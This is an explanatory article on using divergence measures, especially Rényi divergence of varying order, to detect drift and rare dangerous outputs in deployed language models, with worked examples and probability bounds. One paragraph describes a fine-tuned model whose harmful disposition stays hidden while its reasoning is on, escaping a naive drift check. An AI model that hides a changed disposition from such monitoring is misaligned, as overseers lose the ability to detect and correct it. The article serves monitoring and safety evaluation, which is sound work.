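# Divergence measures for detecting distribution shift and rare outputs in machine learning models

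## What is compared when a model is checked for drift?

People use a machine learning model for months or years after its developers test and release it. During that time, the inputs change, the facts that determine the right answers change, and often the model itself changes. Drift detection looks for these changes by comparing recent data with earlier data that someone has accepted as normal.

A divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Divergences, including the Rényi family, which has an adjustable parameter called the order, differ considerably in how strongly they respond to outputs that almost never occur. Operators often care about exactly those outputs. A divergence gives only the size of a change, not the chance of detecting it from the available data or the harm it does. A large shift can be harmless, while a very small one may mean that a dangerous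 answer that used to appear once in a million conversations now appears once in a thousand.

### Inputs and outputs

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies, so each input has a distribution of outputs. The inputs also have a distribution, since users send some requests every minute and others once a year.

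An operator checks for drift by comparing the deployed distribution, P, with a reference distribution, Q. Q is what counts as normal, for example the replies a model gave when a company approved it. P is what the operator observes now. Drift means any difference between the two, harmful or not.

A model's outputs also depend on its settings, so a reference holds only for the settings that produced it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice. Even when three-quarters of that advice was harmful, the model's answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice. Kaplan then switched off the step-by-step reasoning that precedes each answer, and the answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A check that compared only answers given with reasoning on would have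 missed this drift.

### Where the change can lie

Sometimes only the inputs change. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give the example of a weather model trained on autumn data that starts to receive winter data. The relationship between the measurements and the weather has not changed, but the model now receives data from conditions that were rare in its training data.

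In other cases, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. Khan and Sadaoui give the example of a model that predicts illness from symptoms. When a new strain appears, the same symptoms point to a different disease. Some changes affect both the inputs and their relation to the correct answers. In flu season, more patients have flu but its symptoms stay the same, so coughs become more common and a given cough is more likely to mean flu. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) lists this case separately, as label shift.

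Finally, the model itself can change. For example, a shop that uses an online translation service may get clumsier translations of the same product descriptions because the provider has switched to a cheaper version of its model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons for such changes: saving money, saving capacity at peak hours, or responding to new ways of getting around a model's safety training. Outputs can also change when the same model runs on new hardware or software.

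The terms for these changes are inconsistent. According to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a change in the inputs is called "virtual drift" or "data drift", and a change in the relation between inputs and labels is called "real drift" or "concept drift", while some authors reserve "concept shift" for abrupt changes. Khan and Sadaoui use "concept drift" for all of these changes in the data, so it is safer to ask which distribution changed than to rely on the name.

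What a monitor has to examine depends on the kind of change it is meant to detect. A change in the inputs can be detected from the inputs alone. *DriftGuard* (2026), a monitoring system for software that filters toxic comments, compares short character sequences in a new batch of comments with those in a reference batch. This comparison detects large changes in language but cannot show whether a change matters for safety, so the system also runs four other monitors.

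The relation between inputs and correct answers may change without changing the distribution of the inputs or of the model's outputs. The illness model receives the same symptoms and returns the same diagnoses, but more of them are now wrong. Detecting this requires correct answers, so that the error rate can be tracked. According to Khan and Sadaoui, methods based on errors need those answers and can miss changes that have not yet reduced accuracy, whereas methods that compare distributions don't need the answers but may need a lot of data and are more prone to false alarms. Divergences belong to the second group.

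A model's outputs can change because the model changed or because its inputs did. Suppose a support assistant passes 5% of billing questions and 50% of technical questions to a human. When technical questions make up 10% of the traffic, it passes on 9.5% of all conversations. If their share rises to 50%, it passes on 27.5%, even though the model is the same. The usual remedy is to hold the inputs fixed. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) draw the prompts for both sides of the comparison from one distribution, so any real difference must come from how the model replies to a given prompt.

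### Four divergences, one example

A divergence takes two distributions and returns a number that is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. Unlike an ordinary distance, it may change when the two swap places. Take the support assistant again, with its replies sorted into three categories:

| Reply | Reference Q | Deployed P | Probability ratio P/Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
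| Passes the customer to a human | 0.09 | 0.15 | 1.67 |
| Promises a refund without authority | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5.00 |

Total variation adds up the absolute differences and halves the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)| = ½ (0.10 + 0.06 + 0.04) = 0.10

Total variation distance lies between 0 and 1 and is the largest change in the probability of any group of outputs. Here that group is all replies other than plain answers, which together rose from 10% of replies to 20%.

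The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, weighting each output by its deployed probability:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)) = −0.0942 + 0.0766 + 0.0805 = 0.0629 nats

Divergences computed with natural logarithms are measured in nats. KL divergence is the Rényi divergence of order 1 (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012, *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*).

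Chi-square divergence squares each difference and divides it by the reference probability:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x) = 0.0111 + 0.0400 + 0.1600 = 0.2111

The division gives much more weight to the least common category, refund promises, which account for a fifth of the total variation but three-quarters of the chi-square divergence.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, M, which here is (0.85, 0.12, 0.03):

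JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) = ½ (0.0105 + 0.0146) = 0.0125 nats

It is the same in both directions and can never exceed ln 2, about 0.693 nats.

The same change therefore yields 0.10, 0.0629, 0.2111 or 0.0125 depending on the formula, so a "divergence of 0.1" means little unless the formula is given. Definitions of the same measure also vary. *f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) omits the factor ½ from both total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence, which doubles their values. The "Jensen-Shannon distance" that *DriftGuard* computes is normally the square root of the divergence, which would be 0.112 here.

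Inequalities tie the measures together. *Testing Unate Distributions* (2026) gives a standard chain:

TV ≤ √(½ KL) ≤ √(½ ln(1 + χ²))

In the example, this gives 0.10 ≤ 0.177 ≤ 0.309. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small total variation. The converse fails because of rare outputs. Sason and Verdú point out that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation and still have an arbitrarily high KL divergence. For a finite set of outputs, they quote an upper bound on KL that amounts to 4·TV²/q, where q is the smallest reference probability, so it rises as the least likely output becomes rarer.

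### Swapped arguments and infinite values

Exchanging P and Q lowers the KL divergence in the example from 0.0629 to 0.0439 nats. The exchange inverts the probability ratios and also changes their weights. KL(P‖Q) weights the refund promises by their current share, 5%, while KL(Q‖P) uses their earlier share, 1%. An operator worried about new behaviour will usually want KL(P‖Q), since its weights come from what the model does today.

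A drawback of that direction is that even a very rare reply can make the divergence infinite. Suppose the reference model never promised a refund, so that Q is (0.91, 0.09, 0). The last term becomes 0.05 × ln(0.05/0), which is infinite, and it would still be infinite if the deployed model made such a promise once in a billion replies. Chi-square divergence is also infinite. Total variation is only 0.11, Jensen-Shannon divergence stays below its maximum because M contains half of P, and KL in the other direction is 0.0713.

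A language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every token a nonzero probability, so the true KL divergence between two such models is seldom infinite, but estimates of it often are. A plug-in estimate replaces the true probabilities with observed frequencies. If 1% of the reference model's replies contain a refund promise, a reviewer who reads 100 of them has a 37% chance of finding none. In that case, a single refund promise among the deployed model's replies makes the estimate infinite, even if the model has not changed.

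### What access allows

Anyone who runs a model can read the probability of every possible next token, so the formulas above apply directly to a single token. For whole replies, there are too many terms to add up. Meta's Llama 3 models, for example, have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about 10²⁵⁵ possible replies of 50 tokens. However, multiplying the token probabilities gives the exact probability of any one reply under each model, and the average log ratio of these probabilities over a sample of replies from the deployed model estimates the KL divergence.

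Customers who reach a model over the internet get less information. Some providers return logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to tokens, but only for the most likely few. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned between 5 and 20 logprobs. This is little help with rare outputs, because a token missing from the list has a probability no higher than the lowest one shown, and it could be a thousand times lower. Logprobs also vary when the prompt stays the same. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the logprobs fluctuated around their averages.

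Often only the model's text output is available to compare. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) listed Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude among the models that gave no logprobs at the time, and proposed asking the same question many times and using each answer's share of the responses as its estimated probability. This works for common answers, but an output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 90% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples.

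Researchers call these situations white-box, grey-box and black-box access, although "white-box" usually includes access to the model's internals, which aren't needed to compare outputs. The level of access can differ between the two sides. Someone who buys access to an openly published model can also run the original locally, and so have full probabilities for Q but only samples from P. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test for this case, which checks how the served model's tokens rank among the local copy's probabilities.

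### False alarms and missed changes

Two batches of replies from an unchanged model rarely match exactly, so an estimated divergence is rarely zero, even when the true divergence is zero. Kaplan asks how to interpret a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers (those that go against its safety training) rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. The rise could be due to a real change in the model or to chance.

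If the reference rate is exactly 0.4% and a monitor checks 1,000 independent replies, an unchanged model produces four misaligned replies on average, but it produces nine or more about 2% of the time. If the operator sets the alarm at nine, that 2% is the false-alarm rate, the probability of an alarm when there is no drift. If the true rate has risen to 0.9%, the count reaches nine about 54% of the time. This is the test's power, the probability of an alarm when there is drift. Setting the alarm at seven would raise the power to 79%, but it would also raise the false-alarm rate to 11%. More data makes the threshold easier to choose. With 10,000 replies and an alarm at 54, the false-alarm rate is still about 2% and the power is above 99%.

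In practice the reference rate is seldom known exactly, and samples from the reference are compared with samples from the model being checked. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. Gao and colleagues set their test's false-alarm rate at 5% and tried it on models they had deliberately compressed or watermarked. With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, its median power across these alterations was 77.4%, meaning that it typically missed the change in almost a quarter of the runs.

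## What is Rényi divergence, and what does its order change?

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. Logarithms grow slowly, so a ratio of 1,000 counts only about ten times as much as a ratio of 2, and an output that has become a thousand times more likely adds little unless it is also fairly common. Chi-square divergence uses the ratios themselves, so the same output can add far more to it. Both measures are related to a family of divergences that Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961, in which the order, α, sets how strongly large ratios count.

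### The definition

For any positive order other than 1, the Rényi divergence of P from Q is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α)

Each term of the sum equals P(x) multiplied by (P(x)/Q(x))^(α−1). The sum is therefore the average of (P(x)/Q(x))^(α−1) over all outputs, weighted by the deployed probabilities P(x). Dividing the logarithm of this average by α − 1 gives the Rényi divergence.

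The division at the end undoes the power, much as the square root undoes the squaring in a root mean square, so a Rényi divergence is the logarithm of a kind of average ratio. At order 2 the power is 1, and the average is the ordinary mean. At order 3 the power is 2, and the average is the root mean square. The higher the order, the more the largest ratios dominate the average.

The support assistant from the previous section had ratios of 0.89 for plain answers, 1.67 for handing over to a human and 5 for unauthorised refund promises. The deployed probabilities were 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. At order 2 the average ratio is

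0.711 + 0.250 + 0.250 = 1.211

and its logarithm is 0.19 nats. At order 4 the formula uses the cubes of the ratios, which average

0.562 + 0.694 + 6.250 = 7.506

At order 4, the sum is 7.506, so the Rényi divergence is ln(7.506)/3, or 0.67 nats. Refund promises account for 21% of the sum at order 2 and 83% at order 4, even though the replies are the same.

### Five orders with simpler formulas

van Erven and Harremoës single out five orders as particularly useful. Three of them (0, 1 and infinity) do not fit the formula directly, so their values come from letting the order approach them.

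| Order | Formula | Support assistant (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −ln Q(outputs that P can still produce) | 0 |
| 1/2 | −2 ln Σ √(P(x)Q(x)) | 0.026 |
| 1 | Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), the KL divergence | 0.063 |
| 2 | ln(1 + χ²) | 0.19 |
| ∞ | ln of the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x) | 1.61 |

Order 0 depends only on which outputs have disappeared completely. All three kinds of reply still occur, so the value is 0 even though their frequencies have changed. No other order gives zero for two different distributions. If the assistant stopped handing customers over to humans, the value would be −ln 0.91, or 0.094 nats. Rényi's original version put α = 0 into the formula, which always gives zero. Van Erven and Harremoës instead use the limit as α approaches 0, because it is above zero when outputs are lost.

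Only order 1/2 gives the same value when P and Q are swapped. At order infinity, the opposite extreme from order 0, the value depends only on the output with the largest ratio, however rarely the deployed model produces it.

If the deployed model produces anything that the reference never produces, the divergence is infinite at every order from 1 upwards. At orders below 1, it stays finite as long as the two distributions share some outputs. In the earlier variant where the reference assistant never promised refunds, the divergence of order 1/2 is only 0.062 nats.

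Rényi divergence can be infinite at orders above 1 even when the reference gives every value some probability. van Erven and Harremoës compare a distribution with density e^(−2|x|) with a standard normal reference. The KL divergence is about 0.17 nats, but the Rényi divergence is infinite at every order above 1. Far from the centre, the normal density falls so much faster that the ratio of the first density to the normal density grows without limit. The average of any positive power of this ratio under the first distribution is therefore infinite.

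### How the orders relate to one another

For a given P and Q, the divergence never decreases as the order rises, because it is based on an average of the ratios of P's probabilities to Q's, and higher orders give more weight to large ratios. It stays constant only if the ratio is the same for every output P can produce, as when P drops some of Q's outputs and scales up all the others by the same factor.

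Swapping the arguments connects low orders with high ones. For orders between 0 and 1,

D_α(P‖Q) = α/(1 − α) · D_(1−α)(Q‖P)

so the divergence of order 0.1 in one direction is one ninth of the divergence of order 0.9 in the other. *Relative Entropy via Distribution of Observables* (2022) notes that the rule fails at 0 and 1 themselves.

Rényi divergences of any two orders strictly between 0 and 1 also stay within a fixed factor of each other. For example, the divergence of order 0.9 is at most nine times the divergence of order 1/2, whatever the distributions. Orders above 1 have no such bound, which is why a rare output can affect those divergences so much.

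When the drift is small, the order acts as little more than a multiplier. Write each ratio as 1 + δ(x), with every δ(x) close to zero. The average of δ under Q is zero, because both sets of probabilities sum to 1, and the average of δ² under Q is the chi-square divergence. The sum inside the logarithm is the average of (1 + δ)^α under Q, which is approximately

1 + ½ α(α − 1) χ²(P‖Q)

Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 leaves

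D_α(P‖Q) ≈ (α/2) χ²(P‖Q)

The same small change therefore gives a value at order 2 that is twice the value at order 1 and four times the value at order 1/2, so raw values at different orders are not comparable. An operator who sets an alarm at 0.01 nats and then moves from order 1 to order 2 unintentionally makes the alarm twice as strict for small drift.

"Small" here means that every ratio is close to 1. The support assistant has a chi-square divergence of 0.211, so the approximation gives 0.106 nats at order 1. The true value is 0.063 nats. The approximation is too high because one of the ratios is 5.

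At every order, sorting outputs into broader groups can lower the Rényi divergence but never raise it, so comparing replies by three categories gives a lower bound on the divergence between the full texts. The divergences of independent parts also add up at every order, so a batch of 100 independent replies has 100 times the divergence of one reply.

### An output goes from one in a million to one in a thousand

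Suppose a dangerous answer has probability 10⁻⁶ under the reference Q and 10⁻³ under the deployed model P. We group all other answers into one category, which has probability 0.999999 under Q and 0.999 under P. This grouping leaves the Rényi divergence unchanged if all the other answers became rarer by the same factor.

The ratio for the dangerous answer is 1,000, and its term in the sum is

(10⁻³)^α × (10⁻⁶)^(1−α) = 10^(3α−6)

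The term for everything else stays close to 1 at all the orders considered here, because its ratio is 0.999001.

At order 1/2, the two terms are 0.0000316 and 0.9994994, and they sum to 0.9995310. Multiplying the logarithm by −2 gives 0.00094 nats.

Order 1 has its own formula:

0.001 × ln 1000 + 0.999 × ln 0.999001 = 0.00691 − 0.00100 = 0.0059 nats

The dangerous answer has a large log ratio, 6.9, but KL divergence multiplies it by a probability of one in a thousand.

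At order 2, the rare answer's term is 1 and the other term is 0.998. An answer that makes up a thousandth of the deployed model's output now supplies half of the sum, and the divergence is ln 1.998, or 0.69 nats. At order 3, the rare answer's term is 1,000, the other term is negligible, and the divergence is 3.5 nats. At order infinity, the divergence is ln 1000, or 6.9 nats.

The Rényi divergence rises by a factor of more than 7,000 between order 1/2 and order infinity. The small-drift approximation would be useless here because one of the ratios is far from 1, even though the total variation is only about 0.001. The chi-square divergence is 0.998, so the approximation predicts 0.25 nats at order 1/2, more than 250 times the true value.

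Nothing special happens at order 2 in general. The rare output supplies about half of the sum when the order is

1 + ln(1/P(x)) / ln(P(x)/Q(x))

and it dominates at higher orders. If the answer had gone from one in a billion to one in a million, the ratio would again be 1,000, but this turning point would lie at order 3. The divergence of order 2 would be only 0.001 nats. Order infinity would still give 6.9, because it takes no account of how rare the answer remains.

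The change is hard to find in a sample even though the divergence is large at high orders, because a thousand replies from the deployed model would contain the dangerous answer only once on average.

### The same output almost disappears

In the reverse case, the output has probability 10⁻³ under the reference and 10⁻⁶ under the deployed model. It might be a warning about a rare drug interaction that the model used to give and has almost stopped giving.

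Its ratio is now 0.001, so its term shrinks as the order rises, reaching 10⁻⁹ at order 2. Almost all of the divergence comes from the other outputs, which have become slightly likelier to fill the gap, with a ratio of 1.001. Raising the order has almost no effect on the divergence, which is 0.00094 nats at order 1/2, 0.00099 at order 1, and 0.0010 at order infinity, where it is the log of the largest ratio, ln 1.001.

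If the warning disappears entirely and P scales up the probabilities of all other outputs by the same factor, van Erven and Harremoës show that every order gives the same value, the negative logarithm of the total reference probability of the remaining outputs. Here that is −ln 0.999, or 0.0010 nats, from order 0 to order infinity.

The table compares both changes with an ordinary one, in which a common output rises from 50% to 52% of replies and everything else falls from 50% to 48%. All values are D_α(P‖Q) in nats.

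| Order | Rare output appears (10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³) | Rare output disappears (10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶) | Common output shifts (50% to 52%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00011 | 0.00044 | 0.00008 |
| 1/2 | 0.00094 | 0.00094 | 0.00040 |
| 1 | 0.0059 | 0.00099 | 0.00080 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.0010 | 0.0016 |
| ∞ | 6.9 | 0.0010 | 0.039 |

Swapping the arguments exchanges the first two columns of values. At order infinity, D_α(Q‖P) is 0.0010 nats when a dangerous answer has become a thousand times likelier and 6.9 nats when a warning has vanished. As with KL divergence, an operator should put the deployed distribution first to detect new behaviour and the reference distribution first to detect lost behaviour.

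The same asymmetry appears with continuous quantities, such as two normal distributions with the same centre. If the deployed distribution is twice as wide as the reference, KL divergence is 0.81 nats, and Rényi divergence is infinite at every order from 4/3 upwards. If it is half as wide, the divergence is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at any order. Widening produces larger divergences because it puts probability in the tails, where the reference has almost none, whereas narrowing moves probability towards the centre, where the reference already has plenty.

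In *Precision-Recall Curves Using Information Divergence Frontiers*, Djolonga, Lucic and colleagues (2020) use Rényi divergence to evaluate generative models, such as image generators. These models can fail by producing things unlike the real data or by leaving out parts of it, and a single score mixes the two failures. They introduce a third distribution that lies between the model and the data, measure its Rényi divergence from each, and plot the pairs of values as a curve that shows the two failures separately. They describe the divergence as "less forgiving" at higher orders, which holds when the first distribution puts probability where the second has little.

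### Which orders are sensitive to rare outputs?

Papers give opposite answers to this question.

Liu, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) favour high orders in *Convergence of Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, which studies how closely diffusion models match the distribution they are meant to learn. These models generate images and other data by removing noise step by step. The researchers argue that KL divergence and total variation can hide serious mismatches in regions of low probability. Their example compares a standard normal distribution, used as the reference, with a copy that has 0.1% of its probability moved to a bump centred m standard deviations away.

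When m is 2, the reference produces values near the bump fairly often, and the divergence of order 2 is only 0.00005 nats. It climbs steeply once m passes about 3.7 and reaches about 22 nats at m = 6, where KL divergence is still about 0.01 nats. Liu and colleagues explain the gap by how the size of the bump enters each measure. KL divergence multiplies the bump's contribution by its size, so a bump of 0.1% shrinks the result roughly a thousandfold. At orders above 1, once the bump dominates the sum, its small size only subtracts a fixed amount. At order 2, that amount is 2 ln 1000, or 13.8 nats, from a total that grows as m².

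Prasad, Borah and colleagues (2025) favour low orders of Rényi divergence in *A Benchmark for Text-to-Image Alignment and Kernelized Direct Preference Optimization*. They introduce DETONATE, a set of about 100,000 pairs of hateful and harmless images, and a method for training image generators to prefer the harmless ones. The method penalises the generator for moving too far from a reference model, and Rényi divergence is one of the penalties they try. They write that low orders such as 0.5 emphasise rare outputs, while higher orders focus on regions of high probability.

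Their formula puts the newly trained model first and the reference second, as D_α(P‖Q) does here. The claim is therefore backwards for outputs that the new model has started to produce. In the first column of values, the divergence rises from 0.00094 nats at order 1/2 to 0.69 nats at order 2.

Low orders do emphasise rare outputs that the new model has stopped producing, but only relative to other changes. The divergence itself can't be larger at a low order, since it never decreases as the order rises. At order 0.1, the vanished output gives a divergence more than five times as large as the common output that went from 50% to 52%. At order 1 the two divergences are nearly equal, and at order infinity the vanished output gives about a fortieth as much as the common one.

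In experiments by Prasad and colleagues, the versions of their methods with Rényi divergence mostly did better than those with KL divergence. For example, one method applied to the image generator Stable Diffusion XL had a toxicity score of 0.12 with Rényi divergence and 0.14 with KL divergence. But the experiments compared Rényi divergence only with other penalties, so they don't show how changing its order affects the results.

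The idea that low orders suit rare outputs may come from ecology, which uses the same mathematics to measure species diversity. Ecologists use Rényi entropy, in which low orders count rare species almost as much as common ones and high orders mostly reflect the most common species. Rényi entropy amounts to comparing a distribution with the uniform distribution, which gives every possibility the same probability.

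In *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov–Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fernández, Jiménez-Cordero and Paris (2026) measure whether a small neural network's response to its inputs is concentrated in a few of many quantities or spread evenly over them. At small orders, their measure reflects how many of the quantities are above zero, and at large orders it reflects the largest one.

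For example, let Q give each of four outputs a probability of 1/4, and let P be (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0). Order 0 gives −ln 0.75, or 0.29 nats, and depends only on how many outputs have nonzero probability under P. Order infinity gives ln(0.7/0.25), or 1.03 nats, and depends only on the probability of the most common output. When the reference Q is uniform, the most common output under P always has the largest ratio of P to Q, so the rule of thumb from ecology that high orders focus on regions of high probability holds. It fails for language models because their reference distributions are very far from uniform, and the largest ratio may well belong to an output that almost never occurs.

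### Different scalings of the definition

Some authors use a different factor in front of the logarithm. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) divides by α(α − 1) instead of α − 1. It also swaps the letters used above, with P for the baseline model and Q for the alternative. The paper examines how far off a model's estimate of a rare event, such as an early battery failure, could be if the model is wrong about the tails. One of its examples uses 124 battery lifetimes, which include very few early failures and so give little information about that part of the distribution.

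Their values equal those of the usual definition divided by the order. The dangerous answer that went from one in a million to one in a thousand gives 0.35 at order 2 instead of 0.69. With this scaling, every order gives about half the chi-square divergence for small drift, which makes the orders easier to compare. Swapping the arguments turns order α into order 1 − α with no extra factor, and order 0 becomes the KL divergence with its arguments exchanged. But the values no longer have to rise with the order.

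Under this scaling, the divergence for the output that almost disappears falls as the order rises, from 0.0059 at order 0 to 0.0019 at order 1/2, 0.00099 at order 1 and 0.0005 at order 2. A reader who saw only these figures would conclude that low orders are more sensitive. The base of the logarithm can also vary. Some papers use base 2 and report bits, so 0.69 nats becomes 1.0 bit.

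## How far can a rare output's probability rise while the divergence stays small?

Suppose a company approved a model that gave a certain dangerous answer with probability one in a million, and the deployed model's divergence from the approved one is only 0.1 nats. Depending on the order of the divergence, the dangerous answer may now be barely more likely than before or may make up more than 1% of replies. The calculations here assume the divergence is known exactly, since estimating it from samples is a separate problem.

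### Merging outputs into "event" and "no event"

The limits come from the data processing inequality, which states that transforming the outputs of both distributions in the same way never raises a divergence. Grouping outputs, discussed earlier, is one such transformation. The inequality also covers random ones, such as sorting by a reviewer who sometimes puts a reply in the wrong category. Van Erven and Harremoës prove the inequality for every order from 0 to infinity.

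Merging outputs can lower the divergence, as it does when the support assistant's plain answers and handovers to a human are combined into one category. The order-2 Rényi divergence falls from 0.19 to 0.15 nats. Separately, plain answers contribute 0.711 to the sum in the Rényi formula and handovers contribute 0.250, for a total of 0.961. The merged category has a probability of 0.95 under P and 0.99 under Q, so it contributes 0.95²/0.99, or 0.912. The contribution is smaller because merging replaces the two ratios of P to Q, 0.89 and 1.67, with their average weighted by Q, 0.96, and the square of this average is smaller than the average of the squares.

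Now merge everything into two outcomes, an event E (such as "the reply contains the dangerous answer") and its absence. If D is the divergence between the full distributions, then for orders above 1

P(E)^α Q(E)^(1−α) + (1 − P(E))^α (1 − Q(E))^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)D)

The second term is never negative, so the inequality still holds without it. Solving for P(E) gives

P(E) ≤ (e^D Q(E))^((α−1)/α)

As the order grows, the exponent approaches 1, and at order infinity the bound is simply

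P(E) ≤ e^D Q(E)

*Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) calls this bound "probability preservation". Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the results of a computation, and the bound turns a limit on the divergence into a limit on the probability of any particular result.

The event E can be any set of outputs, including one nobody thought of when the company approved the model. At order infinity the bound is also as tight as possible, because the divergence equals the logarithm of the largest ratio P(E)/Q(E) over all events (van Erven and Harremoës).

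### The limits at 0.1 nats

Dropping the second term makes the general bound looser than it has to be. Keeping both terms gives the exact limit, which at order 2 is

P(E) ≤ Q(E) + √((e^D − 1) Q(E)(1 − Q(E)))

With a divergence of 0.1 nats and a reference probability of one in a million, P(E) can rise to at most 0.000325, or about 3 in 10,000. The general bound gives a looser limit of 1 in 1,000. A model reaches the exact limit of 0.000325 if the event becomes more likely and the probabilities of all other outputs shrink by one common factor.

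The table gives the highest P(E) that is compatible with a divergence of 0.1 nats.

| Order | Exact limit, Q(E) = 1 per million | General bound, Q(E) = 1 per million | Exact limit, Q(E) = 1 per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 96,000 per million | none | 95,000,000 per billion |
| 1 | 11,900 per million | none | 6,800,000 per billion |
| 2 | 325 per million | 1,050 per million | 10,300 per billion |
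| 3 | 61 per million | 107 per million | 605 per billion |
| 10 | 4.1 per million | 4.4 per million | 8.2 per billion |
| ∞ | 1.1 per million | 1.1 per million | 1.1 per billion |

A KL divergence of 0.1 nats lets the one-in-a-million answer rise to about 1.2% of replies, almost 12,000 times its old rate. If the answer was a thousand times rarer to begin with, the limit falls only to 0.68%. A small KL divergence therefore only weakly limits how many times likelier a very rare output has become. For the same thousandfold difference in rarity, the limit falls by a factor of about 32 (the square root of 1,000) at order 2, and by the full factor of 1,000 at order infinity. At order 1/2, even an output that the reference never produces can reach 9.5%.

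A similar bound applies to outputs that should not disappear, with the arguments of the divergence swapped. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026), a paper in information theory, states it as

P(E) ≥ Q(E)^(α/(α−1)) · e^(−D_α(Q‖P))

If a drug warning used to appear in 1 in 1,000 replies and D_α(Q‖P) is at most 0.1 nats, the exact lower limit on the warning's new rate is about 9 in a million at order 2 and 905 in a million at order infinity.

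For some changes to a model, theory limits the divergence in advance. In best-of-n sampling, the model drafts n replies to a prompt, and the system returns the one a scoring model rates highest. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, uses the data processing inequality to show that, under mild conditions on the scores, the KL divergence of the returned replies from the original model's is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, and that the bounds on Rényi divergence approach ln n as the order increases.

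With 16 drafts, the divergence is 1.84 nats at order 1 (KL) and 2.77 nats at order infinity. The KL figure alone doesn't rule out that a one-in-a-million answer now makes up 17% of replies. The order-infinity figure limits it to 16 in a million. A direct check gives the same limit, because the system can return the answer only if at least one of the 16 drafts contains it, and each draft has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so.

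### Rare events under a wrong model

Engineers face the same problem when they use an approximate model to calculate the probability of a rare failure, such as a queue overflowing its buffer. Here Q is the model and P is the real system.

Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, derive the event bound for this purpose and a more general version for averages that depend mostly on rare, extreme values. An older formula uses KL divergence to limit the error in ordinary averages, but Atar and colleagues argue that it is not useful for rare events, where relative error usually matters more than absolute error.

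Suppose a failure that builds up over n steps has probability e^(−0.5n) under Q. If the order-2 divergence is 0.1 nats per step, the event bound limits the failure's probability to e^(−0.2n), which is about 2 in a billion after 100 steps. If only the KL divergence is limited to 0.1 nats per step, the probability can be about 20% however many steps there are. *Information-theoretic applications of the logarithmic probability comparison bound* (2014) develops this kind of comparison, in which a known rate of decay under one model limits the rate under another.

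So far the divergence has been the same at every order, but for a real pair of distributions it usually grows with the order. Raising the order then improves the exponent in the event bound but also increases the divergence, so the best order is an intermediate one. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, choose the order that gives the tightest bound for each level of rarity.

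For example, suppose a measurement follows a standard normal distribution under the reference, and its mean then rises by half a standard deviation. The divergence of order α is α/8 nats. Values above 4.75 had a probability of one in a million before the shift. The event bound limits their new probability to 1,100 in a million at order 2, 12 in a million at order 10.5, and 600 in a million at order 50. At order infinity, the divergence is infinite and gives no limit. The true probability is about 10.5 in a million, close to the bound of 12 in a million at the best order.

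Dupuis and colleagues show that even the best order gives no information unless the KL divergence of P from Q is below ln(1/Q(E)), which is 13.8 nats when Q(E) is one in a million.

Another bound limits how strongly a rare event's probability can respond to a small change in one of a model's parameters. For the mean of a standard normal distribution and events with a probability of one in a million, the bound is about 5.3, so raising the mean by 0.01 can raise the probability of any such event by at most about 5% of its value. The Cramér–Rao inequality, a standard tool for averages, gives a much looser bound of about 1,000. An engineer can use the tighter bound to find parameters that barely affect rare failures, without simulating each kind of failure separately.

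In the method of Birrell and colleagues, whose battery example appeared earlier, an engineer describes plausible errors by specifying how quickly large probability ratios become rare. The method converts this into limits on the Rényi divergence across a range of orders, then bounds the rare event's probability over every distribution within those limits, since any of them could be the true one. A limit on KL divergence alone restricts only the average log ratio and does little to restrict the largest ratios.

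They call the simpler approach, a fixed ceiling on the probability ratio, "untenable" in many cases. With such a ceiling, the true probability of very early battery failures would have to shrink at least as fast as the fitted model predicts as time approaches zero, so the engineer could not test the more worrying possibility that it shrinks more slowly.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) apply the event bound to copyright in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. Their reference is a "safe" model whose training data excluded a particular copyrighted work. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its output distribution diverges by at most k bits from that of the safe model for that work.

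With the divergence of order infinity, the event bound applies directly:

P(E) ≤ 2^k Q(E)

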